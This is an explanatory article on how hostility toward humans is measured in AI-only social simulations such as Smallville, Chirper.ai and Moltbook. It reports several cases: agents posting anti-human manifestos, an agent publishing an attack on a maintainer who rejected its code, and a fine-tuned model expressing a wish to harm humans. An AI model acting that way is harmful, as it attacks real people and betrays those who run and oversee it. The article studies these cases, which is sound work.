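# Collective behaviour and hostility toward humans in AI-only social simulations, from Smallville to Moltbook

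## AI-only social systems and how hostility toward humans is counted

An AI-only platform is a simulated world or website where, by design, only AI agents act, while humans watch or set the agents up. Researchers and companies have built such platforms since 2023, when Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents, and Chirper.ai, a social network of bots, appeared. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum, followed in January 2026 and drew agents from many owners.

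Some of Moltbook's agents posted manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the manifestos made news around the world and that people cited them as evidence of an emerging machine intelligence. It is hard to tell whether they marked a change without a baseline, an earlier measurement that counted the same thing in the same way. But the platforms differ in their software, their models and the people behind the agents, and researchers have counted hostility in several incompatible ways.

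### Agents, scaffolds and operators

A language model on its own only continues text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes its task as predicting which words are most likely to come next in a given sequence, based on the mass of human writing on the internet. The model produces a word or part of one, a program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In this basic setup, the model cannot look anything up and keeps no record of earlier sessions.

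An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can remember, choose actions and carry them out. On a forum, for example, the software periodically gives the model a text containing a description of the agent's character, notes from earlier sessions, the latest posts by other agents, and a list of permitted actions such as posting, replying or voting. The model continues the text. If the continuation contains a reply to a post, the software publishes the reply and stores a note of it for the next session.

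The scaffold is all the software around the model, meaning its prompts, memory, schedule, tools and list of permitted actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in nearly the same sense. It also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the product around it, such as ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, writes its instructions and can intervene in what it does. Those instructions usually include a persona prompt, the text that specifies who the agent is.

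Changing the scaffold, model or operator can change the amount of hostility on a platform, even if the other two stay the same. In a closed simulation, one team controls all three. It picks the model, writes every persona and the rules of the world, and can rerun the same simulated days with one thing changed. On a public network, thousands of strangers make some of those choices and don't have to publish them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) classes Smallville and Project Sid (a simulation of about 1,000 agents) as closed, and Chirper.ai and Moltbook as open. The two open platforms are quite different, though. Chirper.ai's agents run on preset models, while most of Moltbook's agents connect from their owners' machines.

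Closed simulations also differ in that their designers give agents goals, memory and a social setting to bring out social behaviour, as Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues point out in *Form Without Function* (2026). A typical Moltbook agent works through a short checklist that it fetches from the site every 30 minutes. Agents in a simulated town may therefore be friendly because of how their designers set them up.

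Humans can get into a public network designed for AI agents, so "AI-only" describes its population only roughly. For a time, Moltbook's unsecured database let people post as any agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts from a single Moltbook account in 15 days, or more than 400 a day. That looks like automation, but the study did not check that every account was non-human.

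Bots were replying to each other on forums well before these systems. Reddit's r/SubredditSimulator, from 2015, had some 250 bots, according to Bruns's *The Bots of the Subreddit Simulator* (2023). They wrote posts using a Markov chain, a simple statistical method that picks each next word from those that followed the last few words in a sample of real posts. A 2019 successor used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its maker trained it on comments from 130 Reddit forums and had a script choose at random which bot replied next, as the introductory post *What is this?* explains. Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) reported one observer's view that these bots were sometimes kind to each other and sometimes awful. Neither forum's bots had goals or chose when to post, so they were not agents in the present sense, but even the older forum's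 bots produced abusive posts. Vice's *even the bots on this reddit simulator are full of hate today* described them shaming fat people and attacking Reddit's chief executive in the forum's first days, when real users were flooding the site with such posts to protest new anti-harassment rules.

### Four kinds of hostility

Reports on these platforms often group together four different things: rude language in general, hostility between agents, anti-human statements, and harmful acts against people.

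Toxicity is rude, insulting or threatening language as scored by a classifier, regardless of its target. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Perspective API, a service that scores comments for publishers, defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make other people leave the conversation. The service scores insults, threats and attacks on identity separately. An agent can get a high toxicity score for swearing about a broken spreadsheet and a low one for calmly arguing that machines should replace humanity.

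Hostility between agents need not involve humans. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month, found that hostile posts early in a thread increased conflict in later replies. However, agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to drop out of it.

An anti-human statement is a post or remark that expresses hostility toward humans as a group, whatever caused it. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Moltbook manifesto that called for the "total deletion" of human influence and is not known to have led to any injuries.

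An agent can harm people only if it can affect the world outside the platform. In Emergence World, a simulation from May 2026, agents set fire to a police station, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), but the station and its occupants were virtual. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints an account by Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, who had rejected code from an agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh's character. The post harmed a real person, but it was not a statement about humanity. Scams also harm people, often while using friendly language.

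The labels in the large studies don't match these distinctions. Zerhoudi and colleagues class 17.3% of about 2.5 million Moltbook posts and comments as "manipulative", a label that covers anti-human rhetoric, love-bombing (winning influence through a flood of affection), fear appeals and demands for obedience. *When Agents Talk* (2026) uses almost the same label and reports 12.88% of posts. Zhang and colleagues searched for anti-human keywords and found 646 matching posts among 137,485, or 0.47%. The samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions, and 17% would be much too high as an estimate of the anti-human share of Moltbook.

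A keyword search misses hostility in unusual wording and counts jokes and rebuttals as hostile. Zhang and colleagues describe the anti-human content they found as often satirical. They separately counted 74,138 mentions of conflict, so a total that combined conflict with hostility toward humans would consist almost entirely of conflict.

### A share of what?

Even an accurate count of anti-human posts means little without a denominator. Suppose 1,000 agents write 100 posts each, and ten of them write all 200 anti-human posts. Then 0.2% of all posts are hostile to humans, and 1% of agents have written at least one such post. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 posts mention humans, 10% of those are hostile.

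All of these figures are correct. The 0.2% shows how often a visitor would run into hostility, the 1% shows how many agents produce it, and the 10% describes the tone of posts that mention humans. If one person runs all ten agents, counting operators would give another figure, perhaps the most useful one.

Hostility on Moltbook was at least as concentrated as in the invented case. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative and malicious items to ten authors out of 30,528. Li reports that security researchers at the company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. That is an average of 88 agents per account, so ten hostile agents could easily belong to the same owner.

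The total number of posts can also change for reasons unrelated to hostility. Around 1 March 2026, Moltbook rewrote its checklist and told agents not to post merely because time had passed. Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. If the number of hostile posts had stayed the same, their share of all posts would have nearly doubled without any agent becoming more hostile.

Measured hostility also depends on whether the agents had any reason to mention humans. In a simulated town where every agent plays a human villager, the agents have little reason to discuss humans as a separate group, so an anti-human rate of zero would be close to meaningless. Moltbook's instruction file, by contrast, suggested that an agent share something it had helped "your human" with, and Li found "my human" talk in 17.2% of posts before a shutdown at the start of February 2026.

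The anti-human rate depends on which posts it is measured against. Using keyword lists, Zhang and colleagues counted 13,644 pro-human posts and 646 anti-human ones, a ratio of 21 to 1. The anti-human posts were 0.47% of all posts but, if no post matched both lists, about 4.5% of the posts that took a side. A platform that gave its agents no cue to talk about their owners could have a lower anti-human share of all posts but a higher share of the posts that took a side.

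### Where a hostile sentence comes from

If an agent writes that humanity is obsolete, the source could be a persona prompt, a human's request, imitation of other agents, or some tendency of the model itself. The sentence would look the same in every case, because the model continues a single text that combines all these influences.

A very simple persona prompt can produce hostile output. Fiction has many AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves, and Shanahan and colleagues expect a model with a suitable prompt to play such a character. This is role play, meaning output that follows a character or scenario supplied by a prompt. The account that posted the "total deletion" manifesto was named "evil", which suggests a hostile persona but is weak evidence of one. The operator may instead have asked for an anti-human post directly, without giving the agent a hostile persona.

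Agents imitate the posts they see in their feeds. An agent's scaffold puts other agents' posts into the model's context, and a run of manifestos there makes the model more likely to write another. This fits the spread of conflict within threads reported in *MoltNet*. It also fits an observation by Deepak Akkil of Emergence AI, the company that built Emergence World, who told Shaastra that both hugs and crimes spread from agent to agent.

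The model's own tendency is the hardest to identify. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. It cites experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm humans. This was a real tendency of the model, since neither the coding tasks nor a persona prompt had introduced the subject.

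Another example from Marks and colleagues points the other way. They began the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is the stock goal of dangerous AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on those stories. They are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether a model has any agency beyond the character it plays.

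In practice, a single incident can have several causes. MJ Rathbun's operator, who came forward anonymously, denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh or reading it before it was posted. The agent's persona file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole", along with an instruction not to let "humans or AI" bully it. The file also included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had been added. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, and the operator had switched it between models from several companies. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. Calling the episode role play would not make it harmless. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing a part and acting for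 itself starts to blur once a role-playing agent can affect the world, for instance through email.

Shambaugh had the persona file, the operator's statement and a public record of the agent's actions. Researchers who collect forum posts usually have the text, the account name and the time of posting. Li's test uses the posting times, since an agent on a timer posts more regularly than one that a person prompts at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked which habits changed when Moltbook changed its instructions. Posting volume changed but the flattering tone did not, so they attribute the tone to the models. Neither method rules out the influence of a persona, because an agent that posts regularly, whatever the site's instructions, may still be following a hostile character that its owner wrote weeks earlier.

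## Smallville in 2023: a simulated town of 25 agents

Smallville is a town in a simple video-game world that resembles The Sims, with houses, a café, a bar, a park, shops and a college dormitory. In 2023 researchers from Stanford University and Google put 25 agents in it, each playing a human resident. They wanted characters that viewers would find believable over days, whereas earlier work with language models had mostly produced single responses to single situations (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, *Generative Agents*, 2023).

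Smallville soon gained a reputation for niceness. In *Inside Smallville, the wholesome village populated solely by AIs*, Waite (2023) joked that a world full of AI might sound like the aftermath of *Terminator* but turn out to be cute. Whether this niceness predicts how agents behave on later platforms depends on its source, which could be the personas, the scaffold, the setting or the model.

### From a paragraph of biography to a day's behaviour

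Each agent started from one paragraph, its persona prompt. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, a music student, and he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The scaffold split this paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as one of John's first memories. It also kept a short summary of each agent, which it periodically updated from the agent's memories and included in many prompts. John's character could therefore drift as he gained new memories.

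The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was still invitation-only. An agent "decided" something when the scaffold sent the model a written question and acted on the answer. Park and colleagues describe such wording as shorthand that does not imply genuine agency.

At each step of the game, a server sent every agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range. The scaffold stored these observations in a memory stream, a list of records in plain English, each with the times it was created and last retrieved. Most records were trivial. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a Stanford lecture, Park (2024) shows part of the stream of Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café. The excerpt records that a chair is empty and, three times, that Giorgio is playing the piano.

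A stream like this soon grew too long for the model to read at once, and summarizing all of it produced bland answers. So before most prompts, the scaffold scored every record on recency, importance and relevance, and picked out the top few.

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the record. (The first preprint gives 0.99.)
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10, which the model gives when the record is created. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
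- Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current question. The scaffold turns both texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes the cosine similarity between them, which is higher when the vectors point in similar directions.

The scaffold then rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

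score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

The α's are weights, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1. The prompt includes as many of the highest-scoring records as fit.

Suppose someone asks Isabella what she is most looking forward to, and her memory holds three records. The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
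|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering decorations for the party (10 hours ago) | 0.951 → 0.75 | 6 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.38 |
| A friend's break-up (40 hours ago) | 0.818 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.65 → 0.25 | 1.25 |
| The refrigerator is empty (1 hour ago) | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only one record, it includes the one about the decorations, and the agent talks about the party. The raw recency values are close together because the decay is slow, but rescaling stretches them over the full range from 0 to 1. Retrieving a record also resets its recency, so it is more likely to be retrieved again.

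With retrieval alone, the agents were poor at drawing conclusions. For example, Klaus Mueller, a student, chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection, which ran whenever the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, about two or three times a day. The scaffold showed the model the agent's latest 100 records and asked for three questions it could answer from them. It then retrieved memories for each question and asked the model for five insights, with the numbers of the records that supported them. One insight was that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification. The scaffold stored the insights as memories too, so later reflections could build on earlier ones. With reflection, Klaus instead chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

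Planning was meant to keep agents from repeating themselves. When the scaffold prompted the model for what Klaus should do at each moment, he ate lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00. So the scaffold first prompted it for a plan of the whole day in five to eight parts, then broke the parts into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. It also stored these plans in the memory stream.

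When an agent noticed something, the scaffold prompted the model to decide whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. In one example, John comes home and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The scaffold retrieves John's memories of Eddy, and the model outputs a suggestion that John ask about the music Eddy is composing for a class. The scaffold then rewrites the rest of John's plan and generates a conversation line by line, using each speaker's memories of the other, until one of them ends it.

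Users could write a new resident's biography, walk around the town as a resident, or question an agent while posing as someone else, such as a reporter. They could also change the state of objects. When a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made breakfast again. Users could speak as an agent's "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat what they said as a command. When a user instructed John this way to run for mayor against Sam Moore, he entered the race and told his wife and son.

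### The interviews

Park and colleagues first tested whether each part of the scaffold made the agents more believable. After two game days, they asked each agent 25 questions on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections, both with all its memories available and with some kinds of memory switched off. For comparison, one crowdworker per agent watched a replay of the agent's life, read its memory stream and answered the questions in character.

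They then recruited 100 evaluators online. Each watched a replay of one agent's life, saw five questions, one from each category, and ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. They converted these rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which Xbox Live uses to rate players.

| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflection | 26.88 |
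| Agent without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Agent without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agent with no memory stream. Park and colleagues put the gap between that agent and the full one at about eight standard deviations. This figure can make the gap seem larger than it was, because the standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about a rating, not the variation in evaluators' opinions. That uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

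The crowdworkers were also fairly easy to beat. They were not actors or experts, and the researchers had other workers redo four of the 25 sets because the originals failed a basic quality check. The comparison between versions of the agent is more reliable. All versions used the same model and personas, so the scaffold alone changed the answers enough for strangers to notice. If anything, the comparison understates the scaffold's effect, because the stripped-down versions answered after two simulated days run with the full agent.

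The full agents still made mistakes. Rajiv Patel said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno knew what he planned to discuss with Isabella at her party but was not sure there was a party. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, which is by the 18th-century economist of the same name.

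### Two days of free interaction

For the second evaluation, the researchers let all 25 agents interact for two game days without intervening. They had put one piece of news in each of two agents' memories. Isabella intended to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café, and Sam was running for mayor.

By the end, 13 agents (52%) knew about the party, including Isabella, and eight (32%) knew about the candidacy, including Sam. The preprint says 12 agents knew about the party. The researchers searched the agents' memory streams for the conversations in which they had heard the news, and found that none had made it up.

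The agents also got to know each other. Park and colleagues asked every agent about every other one, and counted a pair as acquainted if each knew of the other. Network density, the share of possible pairs that were acquainted, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of 300 pairs. Of 453 answers about knowing another agent, six (1.3%) were invented.

Isabella invited guests, gathered materials and got Maria to help decorate. Maria, whose persona included a crush on Klaus, asked him to come with her. Five of the 12 invited agents turned up. Of the seven who didn't, three cited a conflicting commitment, such as Rajiv's upcoming show, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go that day.

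In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Park said that the team "didn't design anything at a societal level". This fairly describes how the invitations spread, but the party itself was the researchers' idea. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a later interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Park tells the story as if Isabella had thought of it. The slip is minor in a friendly anecdote, but in a story about a hostile agent it would present an operator's instruction as the agent's own initiative.

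The figures come from a single run, which cost thousands of dollars and took several days of real time. Without repeats, nobody can tell how much of the gap between the 13 agents who knew about the party and the eight who knew about the candidacy was due to chance. Later researchers could afford to repeat such experiments. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a framework for repeatedly running societies of 50 agents with fixed personas.

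### Agents that rarely said no

Park and colleagues list three kinds of odd behaviour during the two days. As agents learned about more places, they chose less suitable ones, and some started going to the bar for lunch. They also missed unwritten rules. Several walked into a one-person dormitory bathroom while someone was using it, and a few entered shops after closing time.

The remaining oddity was that the agents were too polite and cooperative. Mei greeted her husband formally, asked about his day and closed with "It was good talking to you as always". Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespearean reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, even though these ideas did not suit her character. Over time the suggestions changed her stated interests. When the researchers asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested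 in it.

The researchers think this may be an effect of instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests and give responses people rate highly. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They ran the town on only one model and list comparing several models as future work.

An earlier project by Park gives a little evidence that a friendly setting can be enough to make agents get along. Social Simulacra, from 2022, filled imitation Reddit forums with thousands of personas, and Park now likens it to an early Moltbook. It ran on GPT-3, which was hard to steer and lacked the instruction tuning that supposedly made Smallville's residents so agreeable. Park told Sequoia Capital that the personas in a forum about sightseeing in Pittsburgh recommended places and planned trips together. This is only one anecdote, and its topic is unlikely to provoke conflict.

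### Smallville as a baseline for hostility

Nobody measured attitudes toward humans in Smallville. The agents played human characters, so they had little reason to discuss humans as a group. When a real person entered the town by controlling a character, the agents treated that character like any other neighbour.

The interviews would not have brought out any hostility. The researchers asked agents what they would do if their breakfast were burning, what they would give an acquaintance for her birthday and how they would compliment her, but never whom they disliked.

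The nearest thing to hostility in the paper is Tom telling Isabella that he doesn't like Sam Moore and thinks Sam is out of touch with the community. But John told a user posing as a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom had all agreed to vote for Sam. Tom may have changed his mind, or John may have made it up. Park and colleagues present both exchanges as illustrations and do not reconcile them.

Even if someone had read every conversation and found no hostile resident, that would have been weak evidence that such agents are not hostile. If 1% of them were hostile, each independently of the others, a town of 25 would still contain none 78% of the time. In practice the sample is even weaker, because all 25 agents ran on one model with personas written by one team.

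The personas and the setting both favoured peace. John loves to help people, and Eddy's listed traits are "friendly, outgoing, hospitable". Only the mayoral race required residents to compete, and the paper reports none of the crime seen in some later simulated towns. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) attributes polarisation in simulated social networks, which also rely on written personas, to how those personas are constructed.

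*Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, adapted Smallville's memory, retrieval and reflection, using GPT-4, to a competitive game based on the television show *Survivor*, in which agents vote each other out until one is left. It added modules for setting goals and for forming impressions of rivals. Over 23 games, these modules made no clear difference to how long an agent survived, but personas did. When three charismatic agents faced three aloof ones, a charismatic agent won 82% of 17 games, against the 50% expected by chance.

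The experiment shows that agents with this kind of memory will act against each other when the game calls for it, so Smallville's peace was not built into the scaffold. However, voting someone out because the rules require it is not hostility, and the model had changed along with the setting. Smallville's memory system could probably have sustained a feud, too. The model would presumably have rated a bitter quarrel as highly important, each retrieval would have made the next more likely, and reflection could have turned the quarrel into a settled opinion of the other person. No such quarrel seems to have started in the two days, since Park and colleagues mention none.

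Smallville's best evidence about hostility comes from Isabella, who went along with suggestions that did not fit her persona. Friendly behaviour from an agent with a friendly persona is uninformative, but her persona does not explain this agreement. The most likely cause is the model, and the memory stream then made the effect last by feeding other agents' ideas back into her prompts. This is a reason to expect that an agent on a similar model, with a neutral persona and polite neighbours, will lean friendly. If such an agent turns hostile on a later platform, it makes sense to look first for a change in its persona, neighbours, model or operator.

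The same agreeableness could lead agents to go along with hostile neighbours. An agent that rarely says no to a Shakespeare reading may also agree to a campaign against somebody. John's persona described Sam as a kind and nice man, yet one sentence from John's "inner voice" was enough to make him run against Sam.

Smallville's code is public, so researchers could use it to test whether the residents' politeness slows the spread of hostility or helps it. Park and colleagues planted news of a party and a candidacy, then counted how many agents had heard of each two days later. Researchers could instead plant a grudge against one resident and count how many agents come to share it.

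## Chirper.ai from 2023: how a social network of bots worked

Chirper.ai was a social network for AI agents that copied the format of Twitter. Anyone who signed up could write an agent's persona, whereas one research team had written all 25 personas in Smallville. Tens of thousands of agents posted, replied and followed each other for months. Humans could not post. Boing Boing's *chirper is a social network for artificial intelligences* (2023), published in the site's first week, explained that people took part by creating an AI account and letting it act on its own.

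Alex Taylor and Stephan Minos, who both had backgrounds in technology start-ups, launched Chirper.ai on 23 April 2023. Minos said they had the idea over drinks, while wondering what an AI society would look like. By early June the site had more than 45,000 agents, according to *Social Media for AI Bots* (Kallay, 2023).

### From a description to a post

A user could create up to ten agents. The user wrote a short description of each one, and the system generated a name, a picture, an age, a gender, character traits, a short bio and a backstory from it. Kallay described a lover of French fries and got an agent named Sophie. The description could also specify an agent that wanted to take over the world, and some users liked that sort of story. One user commented under Chirper's blog post *From AI Social Network to Simulated AI World* that they had built a world where a character and his followers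 could prepare to conquer the earth.

After that, the agent ran in a loop. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of this loop, covering the site's first month. On each pass, the scaffold prompted the model with relevant notes on the character and its past posts, and the model either wrote a post or chose an action from a list. The agent could search the web or the site, look at trending posts, list posts that mentioned it, or list recent posts from agents it followed.

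Next, the scaffold built the agent a feed of 20 posts. It drew them at random from a pool of up to 50: ten posts the agent had searched for, ten that mentioned it, ten from agents it followed, ten popular ones and ten random ones. The model picked one to three posts to interact with. For each, it could like or dislike the post, follow or unfollow the author, or mention the author in a new post. It also wrote a "thought" for each decision.

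Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, add that a system prompt told each agent to act autonomously, pursue its own goals and build relationships. The site kept short summaries of whether an agent's past encounters with another had been broadly positive or negative, rather than full histories. These summaries were much cruder than Smallville's memory stream. After a quarrel, a summary might record that things had gone badly but not what the quarrel was about.

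Researchers disagree about how far users could steer a running agent. According to He and colleagues, users could only watch during the first month, and Fadaei and colleagues describe the whole first year that way. But *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature that let creators direct their agents to comment on specific posts. The founders also told the podcast Behind The Bots about "Adventures", stories in which a user's choices permanently changed an agent's character. Neither source dates these features. Some of the posts researchers later collected may therefore have come from a human's request, and the published datasets don't seem to mark which ones.

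### The models behind the agents

At first the agents ran on ChatGPT. The developers confirmed this to Li, Yang and Zhao in May 2023 and said they planned to move to GPT-4 (*Are you in a Masquerade?*, 2023). He et al. name GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as the main model of the first month. Smallville ran on the same family of models.

According to Fadaei and colleagues, Chirper.ai switched from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023 and drew on a large pool of model variants. Zhu and colleagues also say it ran on open-source models. However, Fadaei and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as the main model of their study period, which ended in April 2024. That can't be right, because Claude 3.7 came out in 2025. They also say the site moved toward Google's Gemini some time after their data end.

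Minos, one of the founders, told Kallay that the real risk was censors turning the agents into "lobotomized shadows of themselves". On Behind The Bots, the founders said they were developing their own models for humour, conflict and argument, and would accept worse scores for factual correctness. It is unclear how many agents ever ran on these models, but if many did, any quarrelsomeness on Chirper.ai was partly a result of the founders' design choices.

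Chirper.ai's switch from GPT-3.5 to other models in July 2023 complicates any baseline for the site, because an average over its first year mixes about ten weeks of GPT-3.5 with about nine months of other models.

### Five datasets from one site

The two largest studies of the agents' behaviour are by Zhu and colleagues and by Hashemi and Macy (2026). Hashemi and Macy's *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* uses data obtained from the company and covers 32,000 agents that posted in English. Of these, 4,805 had no backstory, which let the researchers check how much the backstories mattered.

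Zhu and colleagues scraped the site instead. They began with 41,689 agents that its "explore" pages recommended, then followed links from each agent to those it followed or exchanged comments with. They compared the results with a year of posts from mastodon.social, the largest server of Mastodon, a Twitter-like network for humans. (Their abstract gives 117,000 Mastodon users, but the data section gives 177,355, of which 6,348 were self-declared bots.)

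| Study | Period | Agents | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and Zhao | April to June 2023 | 36,762 | 544,619 posts, plus fuller histories for 32,232 of the accounts |
| He and colleagues | First 28 days | 33,299 | 312,969 follows, likes, dislikes and mentions |
| Hashemi and Macy | April 2023 to May 2024 | 32,000 | 7 million English posts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not given | 65,856 | 1.5 million posts and 6.3 million comments, in all languages |
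| Fadaei and colleagues | May 2023 to April 2024 | 74,889, cut to 20,080 | 140 million posts, comments and reposts, cut to 1.6 million original English posts |

The similar totals in the two large studies are misleading. Comments make up 81% of Zhu and colleagues' 7.8 million items, and only 69% of the items are in English. Hashemi and Macy count 7 million English "posts" from half as many agents, so their total probably includes comments too. Fadaei and colleagues started from 140 million items, 18 times as many as Zhu and colleagues found. Reposts may account for some of the gap, but nobody has reconciled the figures, so any share of hostile posts depends heavily on which total is the denominator.

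### Follows and mentions

In Hashemi and Macy's data, 42.8% of follows were reciprocated, which they note matches human social networks. Fadaei and colleagues found that reciprocity on Chirper rose substantially over the year. Reciprocity was weaker on Moltbook.

Other features looked less human. An unusual number of agents had between 10 and 25 followers, or followed between 10 and 25 others. Hashemi and Macy looked for removed accounts, platform rules or scripted bots that could explain this and found none. They suspect that the agents follow accounts differently from the way people do. Researchers had previously found similar excesses on human networks and attributed them to bots.

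Two studies together suggest that Chirper.ai was probably a small-world network, meaning that an agent's contacts tend to know each other and a short chain of links connects almost any two agents. Hashemi and Macy conclude that it was not clearly a small world. The average chain was 3.00 follows long, against 2.95 in a random network whose agents had the same numbers of connections. But a small world should have chains about as short as a random network's, so this result is consistent with one. Fadaei and colleagues found that, every week, contacts in their smaller sample knew each other more often than chance would predict.

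Zhu and colleagues found that Chirper.ai depended less on its most prominent accounts than Mastodon did. They measured clustering, the share of an account's contacts that are connected to each other, before and after removing the most prominent 5% of accounts from each network. Average clustering fell from 0.095 to 0.060 on Chirper.ai and from 0.149 to 0.001 on Mastodon.

They also report that 76% of Chirper.ai's agents belonged to one group in which a chain of follows led from any member to any other, compared with 26% on Mastodon. Some of this gap could come from sampling, because a crawl along links tends to miss isolated agents, whereas the Mastodon sample included everyone who posted publicly on the server.

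Zhu and colleagues found that about 31% of posts and comments on Chirper.ai contained a mention (an @-name that addresses another account), compared with 3% on Mastodon. They looked up 232,858 mentions of accounts missing from their dataset and found that 99.83% pointed to accounts that did not exist. In their summary, they wrongly state that 99.83% of all mentions were hallucinated. About 2.4 million posts and comments contained a mention, so if the 232,858 are individual mentions and not distinct names, the false ones were less than a tenth of the total.

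Even some of those were not really inventions. Zhu and colleagues inspected 100 of them and describe two common patterns. In one, an agent writing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean named a real account but left no space after it, so the next words became part of the name. The other consisted of long, apparently random strings. The example they print starts with "u65e5", the Unicode code for a common Chinese and Japanese character, so it looks like ordinary text that some program had garbled. The agents did address accounts that did not exist, but the figure reflects the way software handled East Asian text as much as the models' tendency to make up names.

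### Alike from the start, or alike over time?

Agents that followed each other tended to post about similar things. This could be because agents connected with others like themselves (homophily) or because they became more similar once connected (influence). If the cause was homophily, a cluster of hostile agents would show only that hostile agents had found each other, but if it was influence, a few hostile agents could make the rest hostile too.

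Communities on Chirper.ai first formed along language lines. He and colleagues found no distinct communities after one week but three after two weeks, which closely matched English, Chinese and Japanese. They interpret this as homophily, noting that nobody had told the agents to prefer their own kind. But Li, Yang and Zhao describe the site as having separate channels for different languages. If agents mostly saw posts from their own channel, communities would have formed without any such preference.

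Among the English-speaking agents, communities also formed around subject matter, but the effect was small. The correlation between how often two agents interacted and how similar their posts were was about 0.02. The scaffold may have contributed here too, since an agent that searched for posts about cats got more of them in its feed. He et al. counted dislikes as well as likes as interactions, so two agents that kept disliking each other's posts on the same subject would also have strengthened the correlation.

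Hashemi and Macy used follows instead. They turned each post into a vector, averaged the vectors for each agent, and compared agents by cosine similarity, the same measure that Smallville's scaffold used for relevance. They report that agents were 1.91 times likelier to follow similar agents. Their appendix shows that this is not a likelihood:

ratio = average similarity to agents it follows ÷ average similarity to agents it does not follow

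On average, an agent's similarity to those it followed was 1.91 times its similarity to those it didn't. For example, if its similarity to those it didn't follow averaged 0.20, its similarity to those it did follow would be about 0.38. The difference is clear, but the ratio doesn't measure how likely one agent is to follow another.

To separate homophily from influence, Hashemi and Macy measured similarity at the time of the follow, when a new contact has had little chance to influence the agent. Agents were already more similar than chance would predict. It is unclear from the formula which posts go into each agent's average. If the averages include posts from after the follow, the measure of homophily could include some influence.

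To measure influence, they tracked how similar agents became after they connected. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, it must have started below 0.17, so most new neighbours had little in common. Agents without backstories also converged, which rules out similar backstories as the cause.

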